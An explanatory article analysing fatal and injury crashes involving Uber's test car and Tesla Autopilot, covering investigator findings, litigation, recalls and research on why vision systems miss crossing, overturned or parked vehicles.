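The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software forecast her path wrongly. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on the object's class. If it classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, it usually assigned the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

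Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions and relied only on the new class. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a stationary object or as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Repeated changes of class kept it from building up a history of her movement. It never classed her as a pedestrian because, as the NTSB's final report explains, Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

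In the terms used for vehicles, this was mainly a prediction failure, made worse by a design decision about braking. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, under a rule Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the SUV's path, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had fixed a rule as well as the classifier, and more training pictures alone would have left the rule in place. But the replay used the same crash that had prompted the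 changes, and the new version included other improvements, so the result can't show how much each change contributed or how well they worked elsewhere. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it kept to 25 mph or less.

The same loss of history can happen with a crossing truck. Suppose a camera system locates the truck's front end with a typical error of half a metre in each picture. Comparing two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart then gives the truck's sideways speed with a typical error of 7 metres per second, which is more than the speed of the truck at Delray Beach. If the pictures are a second apart, the error falls to 0.7 metres per second. Software that lost track of the truck every few tenths of a second might never have obtained a usable speed in the four seconds available.

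It is not known whether this happened in Banner's car. Tesla said the vision system did not consistently track the truck, which is consistent with this explanation, but the NTSB's brief on the crash contains no log like Uber's. There is also no evidence that Tesla's software had a rule like the one in the Tempe car.

### What Tesla had changed since Williston

Banner's widow, Kim Banner, sued Tesla. In a 2021 deposition for the case, engineer Chris Payne said that although the company knew about cross traffic, "the Autopilot at the time was not designed to detect that." Another engineer, Nicklas Gustafsson, gave a similar account. According to The Star's *Tesla failed to fix Autopilot after fatal crash, engineers say*, testimony from several engineers showed that Tesla had made no changes to account for crossing traffic between the 2016 and 2019 deaths.

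The excerpts came from a filing by the Banner family's side, which had an interest in choosing the most damaging passages. But according to The Washington Post, Tesla agreed on the central point in its own filings, telling the court that Autopilot was not designed to detect cross traffic reliably. The family used this admission to argue that Tesla had neglected a known danger, while Tesla used it to argue that Banner had misused a product whose limits the company had disclosed.

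The engineers testified that Tesla had made no change specifically for crossing traffic, though it had replaced the camera system and announced the radar plan. We can therefore learn very little from the Delray Beach crash about whether retraining works, because a company has to collect examples of a failure and train on them before anyone can judge the result.

Tesla also had not followed the NTSB's recommendation after Williston to keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic. Six carmakers had received that advice, and all but Tesla had responded officially by the time of the Delray Beach brief in January 2020. During another investigation, Tesla told the agency that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed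 attentive.

This position is hard to reconcile with the limits in Tesla's own manual. It also relies on drivers paying constant attention, and the NTSB pointed out that people are poor at monitoring automation. The agency again gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, but its criticism was broader than in 2017. It listed two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers had such restrictions. NHTSA had written that it had no plans to develop such a check and would act if it found a defect.

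### The Banner lawsuit

Tesla argued that the driver was responsible. In its response to the complaint, it said that nothing had gone wrong with the car and that any car could hit a vehicle that suddenly drove across its path. It argued that Banner could have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road, and that this was undisputed.

The appeal court's opinion in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025) summarises the rest of the argument. Banner was a software engineer who repaired his own cars, and Tesla said he had received repeated warnings. Before using Autosteer for the first time, he had to accept a message saying that the feature was for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. The manual also warned that the cruise control could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph.

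Drivers had been warned, but they had to judge whether the warnings applied to each road. US 441 had a median and clear markings, so it matched most of the description, and the car let Banner switch Autosteer on. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that some users will conclude that a system must be meant to work wherever it turns on.

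In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed Kim Banner to seek punitive damages. He called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's and wrote that one could reasonably conclude that Tesla, through its chief executive and engineers, was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He ruled this way partly because Tesla had not modified the technology, had not limited Autopilot to suitable roads, and used steering-wheel force instead of a camera to check on the driver.

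An appeal court reversed him in February 2025. In cases like this, Florida law requires negligence as serious as that needed for a manslaughter conviction before punitive damages can be awarded. Kuntz, writing for three judges, found that the evidence did not show negligence that serious. The court held that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

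That last argument is stronger for detecting crossing vehicles than for restricting Autopilot by type of road. When NHTSA looked into the Williston crash, it found no carmaker that had designed AEB to brake for crossing vehicles, so reliable detection may well not have been possible in 2019. But the NTSB wrote in 2020 that Level 2 systems could already determine what kind of road they were on and whether it was suitable for their use.

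A court filing of 7 July 2025 disclosed that Tesla and the family had reached a confidential settlement (Insurance Journal, 2025), so no jury considered the case. The appeal ruling dealt only with punitive damages, so the courts never decided whether Autopilot was defective. Marquette University Law School noted that in a separate Autopilot case in Miami that summer, a jury held the driver 67% responsible for a death and Tesla 33%.

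### Virginia, July 2023

Pablo Teodoro III, 57, was driving a Tesla Model Y on US 29 near Opal, Virginia, when a tractor-trailer pulled out of a truck stop onto the road, again a four-lane highway with a median, intersections and driveways. The car ran under the trailer and Teodoro died. Investigators from the Fauquier County Sheriff's Office obtained the car's event data recorder with a search warrant and found that Autopilot had been on. The car was travelling at 70 mph in a 45 mph zone.

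Unlike Brown's and Banner's cars, Teodoro's warned its driver, with messages telling him to take control. *Virginia sheriff's office says Tesla was running on Autopilot* (Krisher, 2023) quotes a spokesman, Jeffrey Long, as saying that the system "was aware of something in the roadway." The brakes came on one second before the impact and slowed the car a little, but Long could not say whether Teodoro or the car had applied them.

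The available data do not show which type of failure occurred. It was a late detection if the car first registered the truck a second or two before the impact, or a response failure if the car registered it earlier but only displayed messages when it should have braked. The software may also have detected an object but predicted that it would clear the lane. The sheriff's office did not say how long before the crash the messages began, and "something in the roadway" does not establish that the software recognised a truck.

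The car's speed left little room for a late reaction. With the same half-second delay and 0.8 g of braking as before, a car needs 78 metres to stop from 70 mph but only 36 metres from 45 mph. A full second of braking at that rate slows it by less than 18 mph. Long said Teodoro would have had more than enough time to stop if he had been driving at the speed limit. Prosecutors dropped a reckless driving charge against the truck driver at the request of the sheriff's office.

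By this time Tesla seems to have tried to improve detection of crossing trucks. The former Autopilot employee told The Washington Post that the company had workers repeatedly label images of semi-trucks perpendicular to its cars, because such trucks were still a serious problem in 2021. Labelling these images is the first step in retraining a detector. However, the account comes from one anonymous source and includes no detection rates from before or after the work, and no software release that used the results. Tesla also began removing radar from new cars in 2021, which made trucks harder for the cars to interpret, according to the Post. Any change in detection would therefore be hard to attribute to either the labelling or the removal of radar.

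The Virginia crash therefore shows that the problem could still kill someone after an apparent attempt to fix it, but it does not show that the attempt failed. Retraining might have led the system to miss only a few crossing trailers instead of most of them, and some crashes would still have followed. The growth of the fleet makes this plausible. NHTSA's Williston investigation covered about 44,000 Teslas, while the 2023 Autopilot recall, which concerned alerts to inattentive drivers, covered 2.3 million, according to Fortune (2025). If the risk per car had stayed the same, a fleet about 50 times larger should have had many more than one such death every three or four years.

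This comparison is weak evidence of better detection because it rests on three deaths. Drivers might have become more attentive or used Autopilot on different roads, and the count leaves out crashes that people survived. A proper test would count how many crossing trucks Teslas encountered on Autopilot and how often the cars braked in time, before and after the retraining.

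## Overturned trucks: Taiwan 2020, Fontana 2021 and Naples 2026

Teslas drove into overturned trucks in Taiwan in 2020, in Fontana, California, in 2021 and near Naples, Florida, in 2026. A truck lying across a highway should be easier to avoid than one crossing it, because it isn't moving, so the car doesn't have to forecast its path, and it may block the road for minutes before a car arrives.

| | Taiwan, 1 June 2020 | Fontana, 5 May 2021 | Naples, 31 May 2026 |
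|---|---|---|---|
| Time and light | 6:44 a.m., clear and sunny | About 2:30 a.m., dark | 3:54 a.m., dark |
| Speed | 110 km/h (68 mph), according to the driver | Not given in the Wall Street Journal's video | 71 mph (114 km/h), possibly not at impact |
| What lay ahead of the car | Roof of a white box truck | Overturned double trailer | Underside of a box truck |
| Evidence of driver assistance | Driver's statement | Tesla's account of warnings and its federal report | Tesla's federal report |
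| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 3 |

### Taiwan: a white roof in daylight

The truck in Taiwan rolled over on National Highway 1 at 6:35 a.m., nine minutes before the Tesla hit it, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). The Drive's *Autopilot blamed for Tesla's crash into overturned truck* reported that it lay across the two left-most lanes. The Model 3 went in through the roof of the cargo box, so it had been approaching a large, plain white panel with the truck's wheels on the far side.

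Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes traffic video of another driver slowing and going around the truck. The truck driver had reportedly put a warning sign 100 metres back. He was standing in the road and had to jump out of the Tesla's way.

The Tesla's driver told police that he had set Autopilot to 110 km/h and expected it to slow down or stop for any obstacle. He braked when he realised that it would not. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reported that smoke came off the tyres as the car reached the truck driver, who was 25 to 30 metres short of the truck. A car at 110 km/h covers that distance in less than a second, and even hard braking at 0.8 g would have left it travelling at about 80 km/h on impact. It would have needed about 75 metres to stop, allowing half a second for the brakes to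 respond.

The driver's statement is the main evidence that Autopilot was on, since the news reports cite no data from the car. The video shows the car holding its speed and lane until the last second, which fits his account, but a distracted person driving manually could have done the same.

At the time, one Tesla owner thought the sensors could not detect the truck's odd shape, and others blamed its white paint or reflected sunlight. A car expert quoted by China Times said that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles. That was an overstatement, because Tesla had designed even its 2016 system to detect stationary objects in the car's path. But radar may well have contributed. The radar filter that can hide part of a crossing trailer could discard an entire overturned truck, because none of it is moving, leaving only the camera to detect it.

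### Fontana: the Wall Street Journal's investigation

Steven Hendrickson, 35, was driving his Model 3 to work on Interstate 210 when he hit an overturned semi-truck in the dark and died. The crash also injured the truck driver and a person who had stopped to help. The California Highway Patrol announced on 13 May that Autopilot had been engaged, then said a day later that it had not yet determined whether it was, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

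There is now stronger evidence that Autopilot was on when Hendrickson crashed. In a 2024 video investigation of Autopilot crashes (transcribed on VoiceTube), the Wall Street Journal found his crash among those Tesla had reported to NHTSA, which since 2021 has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla also said in its defence that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel, and Autopilot issues such warnings while it is steering.

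The public can't see much of what Tesla sends NHTSA because the company considers it proprietary, so the Journal matched Tesla's filings with state crash reports and reconstructed 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 44 of the 222, a Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths.

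The Journal obtained video and partial data from Hendrickson's crash and asked experts to analyse them. One said that these systems tend to fail for reasons such as not having been "trained on the pictures of an overturned double trailer". The truck's lights were visible but in unusual positions. The expert said a person would have realised that something big was blocking the road, whereas a system trained on too few similar examples may not recognise what is there.

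This is an informed guess, because the experts had neither Tesla's training pictures nor a full record of what its software had detected. Tesla said the car began braking before the impact. If so, the software probably detected something, but either detected it too late or responded too late. The 19 warnings suggest Hendrickson had often taken his hands off the wheel, but without knowing when they occurred, we can't tell what he was doing in the last few seconds.

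The Journal had much better data on a different crash near Los Angeles in 2021, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a pickup that had already crashed. An anonymous hacker supplied raw data from the car's computer. When the pickup came into view, one camera detected it and another did not. The software still did not recognise the pickup as the car got closer, and the car hit it at full speed. Notebookcheck's *Hacked Tesla FSD computers disclose alarming raw data on deadly Autopilot accidents* says the Fontana car also hit its trailer at full speed, but the Journal's video says this only of the pickup crash.

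John Bernal, who joined Tesla in 2020 to label images for training, told the Journal that the cameras were poorly calibrated. A truck could appear to be on the ground in one camera's view and five feet in the air in another's. This matches what another former employee told The Washington Post about semi-trucks. If mismatched camera views caused such a crash, adding pictures of overturned vehicles to the training data would not be enough to prevent another.

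### Naples: what "Verified Engaged" means

At 3:54 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a box truck drifted off Interstate 75 near Naples, veered back and overturned across the centre and outside lanes. A passing driver stopped to help. A 2023 Tesla Model 3 carrying five young men then hit him and the underside of the truck, according to the Florida Highway Patrol release reproduced in *Three Dead In Tesla Crash Into Truck And Good Samaritan* (2026). The driver who had stopped and two of the Tesla's passengers died.

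Tesla's federal filing on the crash listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, this means Tesla has confirmed from the car's own data that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was active. Vehicle data is stronger evidence than a driver's statement.

But the label does not show that the system was on at impact. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which summarises Electrek's reading of the Naples filing, states that NHTSA requires a report if a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds before impact. At 71 mph a car travels about 950 metres in that time, so the driver could in principle have switched the system off well before reaching the truck. Tesla withheld the software version, so the public filing does not show whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. It also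 withheld the description of the crash, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the software detected the truck or braked. The 71 mph figure may also have been recorded some time before the impact.

The same label appears in Tesla's report on a 2025 crash in Florida, where a semi hit a Model 3 from behind after the car had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4. That crash had nothing to do with detecting a truck ahead.

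Tesla dropped radar from new Model 3s in 2021, so the Naples car, a 2023 model, had no radar filter that could have screened out the truck. If the system was on and missed the truck, the cameras and their software missed it. The cars in Taiwan and Fontana were built before that change.

### How unfamiliar poses affect image classifiers

An experiment that predates all of these crashes supports the expert's explanation of the Fontana crash. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that recognises an object in its usual position still recognises it when it is rotated.

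The researchers bought detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, and made pictures of them against a plain background. They mainly tested Google's Inception-v3, a network trained on the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet collection to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. To check that their pictures were realistic enough, they first gave the network 36 ordinary views of each object. It labelled 83% of them correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs.

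They then rotated each object at random about all three axes and varied its position and distance. For the median object, the network labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. When it had labelled a pose correctly, turning the object by 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, was typically enough to cause an error. The network also failed on real photographs of vehicles in unusual poses.

The 3% figure overstates the problem for overturned trucks. Many of the random poses would never occur on a road, and distance explains part of the failure, since the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. Even if a car's software labelled an overturned truck as a bus, the car could still brake for it.

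Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector that locates objects as well as naming them, which makes it more like the software in a car. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. The two networks were trained on different sets of photographs, but most photographs of vehicles show them upright, so both sets probably lacked the same poses.

Retraining helped with the objects used for training but barely helped with others. The researchers added the difficult poses to the training data of an older network, AlexNet. Its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven held-out objects from classes in the training set, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what the 30 objects look like from odd angles, but not much about the rest of their classes. This is not surprising with so few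 examples, and a carmaker with thousands of different trucks in its data might do much better.

### What newer models do

Newer networks are much better at recognizing objects at unusual angles, though most still have trouble. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) surveyed 37 networks, and the most robust open-source one failed on 14.5% of random rotations. The networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual position, which is roughly the position of a truck on its side. Abbas and Deny also noted that it would be hard to collect enough photographs of objects in unusual poses, since the best networks learn from hundreds of millions of images.

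*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested networks and people on pictures of 51 kinds of object. They had to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects.

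The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled another network, which made the test harder for the networks than for people. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five networks averaged 80%, still well below people's nearly perfect score.

Among large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on the rotated objects and GPT-4o scored 84.8%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people. By 2024, then, some software could recognise objects in unusual poses almost as well as people could, at least in clean pictures with no background. A car's software may not be able to, because it has to process several video streams many times a second on a small computer.

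Judging how far an object has rotated remains harder. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had rotated. When asked how the rotation compared with 90 degrees, they scored 37.1%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. This weakness matters less for braking than a failure to notice the object, because a car can stop for a truck without knowing how far it has tipped over.

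### How detection falls with distance

The pose experiments mostly used large, clear pictures, but on a highway the car has to detect the truck from far enough away to stop. From 71 mph, stopping takes about 80 metres with the same braking and half-second delay as before.

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) measures how detection changes with distance. The researchers recorded highway driving from a semi-truck with cameras, lidar and radar, trained several recent detectors on 140,000 labelled samples, and tested them on another 25,000. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for the best detector that draws boxes in the camera image and for three that must also place each object in 3D space.

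| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, box in the image (DINO) | 63.9 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 15.3 |
| Camera, 3D position (Far3D) | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 | Not given |
| Lidar, 3D position (TransFusion-L) | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 | Not given |
| Camera and lidar, 3D position (BEVFusion) | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 | Not given |

The camera-only 3D detector did best at short range and almost completely failed beyond 150 metres. The lidar detector lost about a quarter of its score and then levelled off. The image detector declined much more slowly than the camera-only 3D detector, which suggests that cameras often detect a distant object but estimate its position poorly. The scoring methods differ, so the sizes of the two scores are not directly comparable.

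Limited computing power is part of the problem. Ghilotti and colleagues had to shrink the camera images threefold for the detectors to process them. A truck across the road would still be large in the shrunken images. At 100 metres, a 6-metre cargo box would span more than 80 pixels, compared with about 250 at full size.

The 50 to 150 metre column matters most for a passenger car, because the car has to start braking within that range. These scores average over many kinds of object, including small debris and traffic signs, so a detector may do better on trucks alone. They also do not measure Tesla's software.

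### Weighing the explanations

Tesla's warnings point to driver inattention as the explanation, and it was probably a factor in at least two of the crashes. The driver in Taiwan admitted relying on the car. Inattention was also common in a wider set of Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a partly overlapping analysis of 109 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 54%. A car at 71 mph travels about 159 metres in five seconds, which is enough distance for an attentive driver to stop. But inattention explains only why the drivers did not make up for the software's failure, not why the software failed.

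Darkness cannot be the whole explanation either, since the Taiwan crash happened in sunshine, but it may have made the other two worse. When a truck's underside faces the car, as at Naples, any lamps and reflective tape on its sides point at the sky or the road. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of darkness. Alcorn and colleagues tried bright, medium and dark lighting, and the network did badly in all three, but their dark setting was not a highway at night. Only 367 of the 3,828 *TruckDrive* sequences come from night driving, and the published scores do not separate them.

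Limited detection range could explain why a car brakes too late, as in Tesla's account of Fontana, but not why a car keeps going. If the Taiwan car had detected the truck only at 50 metres, it could still have slowed to about 70 km/h before hitting it. Instead it was still at full speed 25 to 30 metres away, where detectors work best.

A lack of training examples fits Taiwan better. The truck was close, well lit and large, but its roof faced the traffic, unlike the trucks that a camera detector normally handles. Filtered radar, miscalibrated cameras and the plain white surface could also have contributed, though that surface would be hard to recognise on an upright truck too. At Fontana, a lack of training examples is plausible, but darkness and range could also explain the failure. Too little information is public about Naples to choose between these explanations.

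These crashes also don't show whether retraining on overturned trucks works. Tesla had a widely publicised example in the Taiwan video eleven months before Hendrickson died, but the reports on these crashes describe no software change made in response. Repeats are also hard to count because Tesla redacts nearly all of the descriptions in its crash reports. By Electrek's tally, the company has filed 4,669 reports of crashes involving driver assistance since 2019, and the public can't tell how many of those cars hit an overturned vehicle.

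## Parked emergency vehicles, 2018 to 2026: crashes before and after a recall

Like an overturned truck, an emergency vehicle stopped in a traffic lane is hard to detect partly because it isn't moving and often stands at an odd angle. Drivers meet stopped emergency vehicles far more often, and NHTSA spent almost three years investigating why Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting them. During the investigation, Tesla updated some cars in September 2021 to recognise flashing emergency lights, and in December 2023 it recalled about 2.03 million cars to add warnings and checks on the driver. Teslas have hit emergency vehicles since both changes.

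### Culver City, 2018

At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck attending an earlier crash was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the vehicle ahead moved into the next lane to go around the fire truck three to four seconds before the crash. The Tesla, which had been travelling at 21 mph, no longer registered a vehicle ahead, so its cruise control accelerated towards the set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, but automatic emergency braking did not activate. The car hit the truck at 31 mph. The truck was empty and the driver reported no injuries.

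Engineers call the lead vehicle's manoeuvre a cut-out. It is difficult for driver assistance because it suddenly reveals a stationary obstacle at short range. But lack of time cannot fully explain this crash. The Tesla covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds, and stopping from 21 mph takes about 10 metres, assuming the same braking and half-second delay as before. If the car had stayed at 21 mph, the software would have had about two and a half seconds to recognise the truck in time to stop.

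The truck was probably harder to detect because it was stationary and parked at an angle. Radar software often discards stationary objects, and a vehicle parked at an angle shows the camera part of its rear and part of its side instead of a square rear view. The car had first-generation Autopilot hardware, like Joshua Brown's at Williston, and its camera chip was trained to recognise vehicles mainly from behind. AEB also required matching detections from the camera and radar, as it did at Delray Beach the following year. The NTSB had no camera data from the crash, so it could not tell which sensor had missed the truck.

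The driver had coffee and a bagel and told investigators that he never saw the fire truck. Autopilot had not detected his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds, but below 25 mph it waited ten minutes before warning a driver. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla responded to the NTSB's findings by saying it had since adjusted the intervals between warnings. The NTSB noted that newer software gave a warning after two minutes at such speeds. An earlier warning could help a distracted driver, but it would not improve the car's ability to detect a fire truck.

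### How flashing lights affect camera detectors

Flashing lights can make an emergency vehicle harder for a camera system to detect. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with a red and blue light bar, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors on each frame and compared their confidence scores (0 to 1) for the Civic.

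With the lights off, the scores for the Honda stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and the scores from three of the detectors fell below 0.4. One of these detectors, SSD, scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

The likely cause is flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. In a test with a blue light, the detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the flash rate the researchers measured with a light sensor. They found similar dips with six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone. The detector Faster R-CNN rarely lost a car with the blue light, but with the red and blue one it scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Adding tracking software, which might have filled in the missed detections, did not help.

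A car at 70 mph travels about 24 metres during each flash cycle, so a detector should get several clear views of a police car on the approach. Flare alone therefore seems more likely to delay braking than to prevent it, unless the software requires consecutive detections before it brakes.

The effect was strongest in the dark. When Feldman and colleagues filmed a Ford Fiesta from five metres away as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in darkness. Most of the crashes that led NHTSA to investigate happened after dark, according to Carrier Management (2021), so flare could have contributed to them. Flare is an unlikely explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened in the morning. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, which may behave differently.

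They then tried retraining. Few night-time pictures of emergency lights were available, so they drew artificial red or blue flashes at random positions on about 27,500 night scenes in a set of 100,000 driving pictures. They also trained a separate network to remove flare from an image before detection. The table gives the share of detections that scored above 0.5 in YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

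| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 89% | 100% |
| SSD | 47% | 27% | 56% |

Retraining on the same pictures improved Faster R-CNN but made SSD considerably worse. For YOLOv3, the result depended on the minimum score counted as a detection, because retraining alone cut the share of scores above 0.7 from 33% to 1%. These scores measure only how confidently the detectors detected real cars, so they don't show whether retraining caused more false alarms.

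### The 2021 update for emergency lights

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes, with 17 injuries and one death, and covers about 765,000 cars.

The next month, Tesla sent an update to certain models. According to NHTSA (2021), it was meant to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, then alert the driver and change the car's speed while Autopilot was on. The update used the lights as a cue instead of treating them as interference, so a car could slow down for them even if it had not detected the vehicle carrying them. But it could not help with a vehicle whose emergency lights were off, and probably not with the fire truck at Culver City, which was parked in daylight.

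NHTSA reminded Tesla that a carmaker must file a recall when it uses a software update to fix a safety defect, and asked whether Tesla would file one. It also asked Tesla to assess how the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. NHTSA's 2022 and 2024 summaries of the investigation do not include such an assessment, which would have helped show whether the update worked.

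In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to a fuller investigation, EA22-002. By then it had identified 16 crashes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). Collision warnings had sounded just before impact in most of them, and AEB had intervened in about half, so the cars often detected the obstacle, but too late. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 230 metres in that time.

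NHTSA had detailed data on 11 of the crashes. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine had received no attention warning until the last minute, so they had apparently satisfied Autopilot's check without watching the road.

One of the 16 crashes, at Desert Center, California, happened in January 2022, after the update. NHTSA did not report whether the car had received the update, or whether it hit an emergency vehicle or a road-maintenance truck.

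### How the investigation led to a recall about driver attention

NHTSA later reviewed Autopilot crashes of every kind. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because it lacked data, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged. The 489 also included 75 crashes with the test version of Full Self-Driving, which the agency counted separately.

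In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145 crashes the car lost grip, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident. The frontal crashes include some with emergency vehicles and others such as the 2023 crossing-trailer crash in Virginia. NHTSA did not report how many involved emergency vehicles.

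In just over half of the 109 frontal crashes with usable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The hazard was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 of the crashes, and for less than two seconds in only 8. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a design that led drivers to trust it too much.

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists 2,031,220 cars, fewer than the 2.3 million that Fortune later reported. It describes the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall to resolve the case.

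The update made visual alerts more prominent and monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on. It also made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and locked drivers out of Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did not describe any improvement in how the cars detect stopped vehicles.

A good argument for this choice is that an attentive driver can compensate for many kinds of missed obstacle, without Tesla first having to collect pictures of each kind. But the remedy works only if the warnings change what drivers do.

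### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the steering assistance.

Frontal crashes made up 45% of the total both before and after the recall, and the shares of the other two groups barely changed. This suggests that the remedy had not reduced one type much more than the others, although 20 crashes are too few to be sure. These shares do not show whether the total number of crashes fell.

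NHTSA also tested the warnings at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in the timing of the warnings before and after the update. The remedy also let drivers turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, which was meant to make it clearer when the system had switched off. This setting was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it even while driving.

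The update reached 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query appears to still be open, since a timeline Digital Trends published in October 2026 gives its opening date but no closing date.

### Fullerton, 2024, and Fairfield, 2026

Just after midnight on 13 June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, where an officer was managing traffic around a fatal crash. The police car's emergency lights were on and there were flares on the road. The officer jumped clear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024), the driver admitted using self-driving mode while on the phone. Police did not confirm whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on.

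A more serious crash happened in Fairfield, California, at about 11:45 p.m. on 13 October 2026. CBS News' *Fairfield I-80 crash injures 2 CHP officers after Tesla hits patrol car* reports that the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 after a fatal crash and was diverting traffic into the slow lane. A Tesla drove through the flares and cones at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Several emergency vehicles at the scene had their lights flashing, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?*

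The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. His statement is the main evidence that the system was on, and after injuring two officers he had a reason to blame the car. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed his statement and that the Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Dashcam video shows the car entering the closure, but not whether he or the system was steering.

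The crash is evidence about the software and the driver monitoring only if his account is right. In that case, the software either did not detect the closure and the patrol car or did not respond to them properly, and the monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or did not wake him. According to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring will not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

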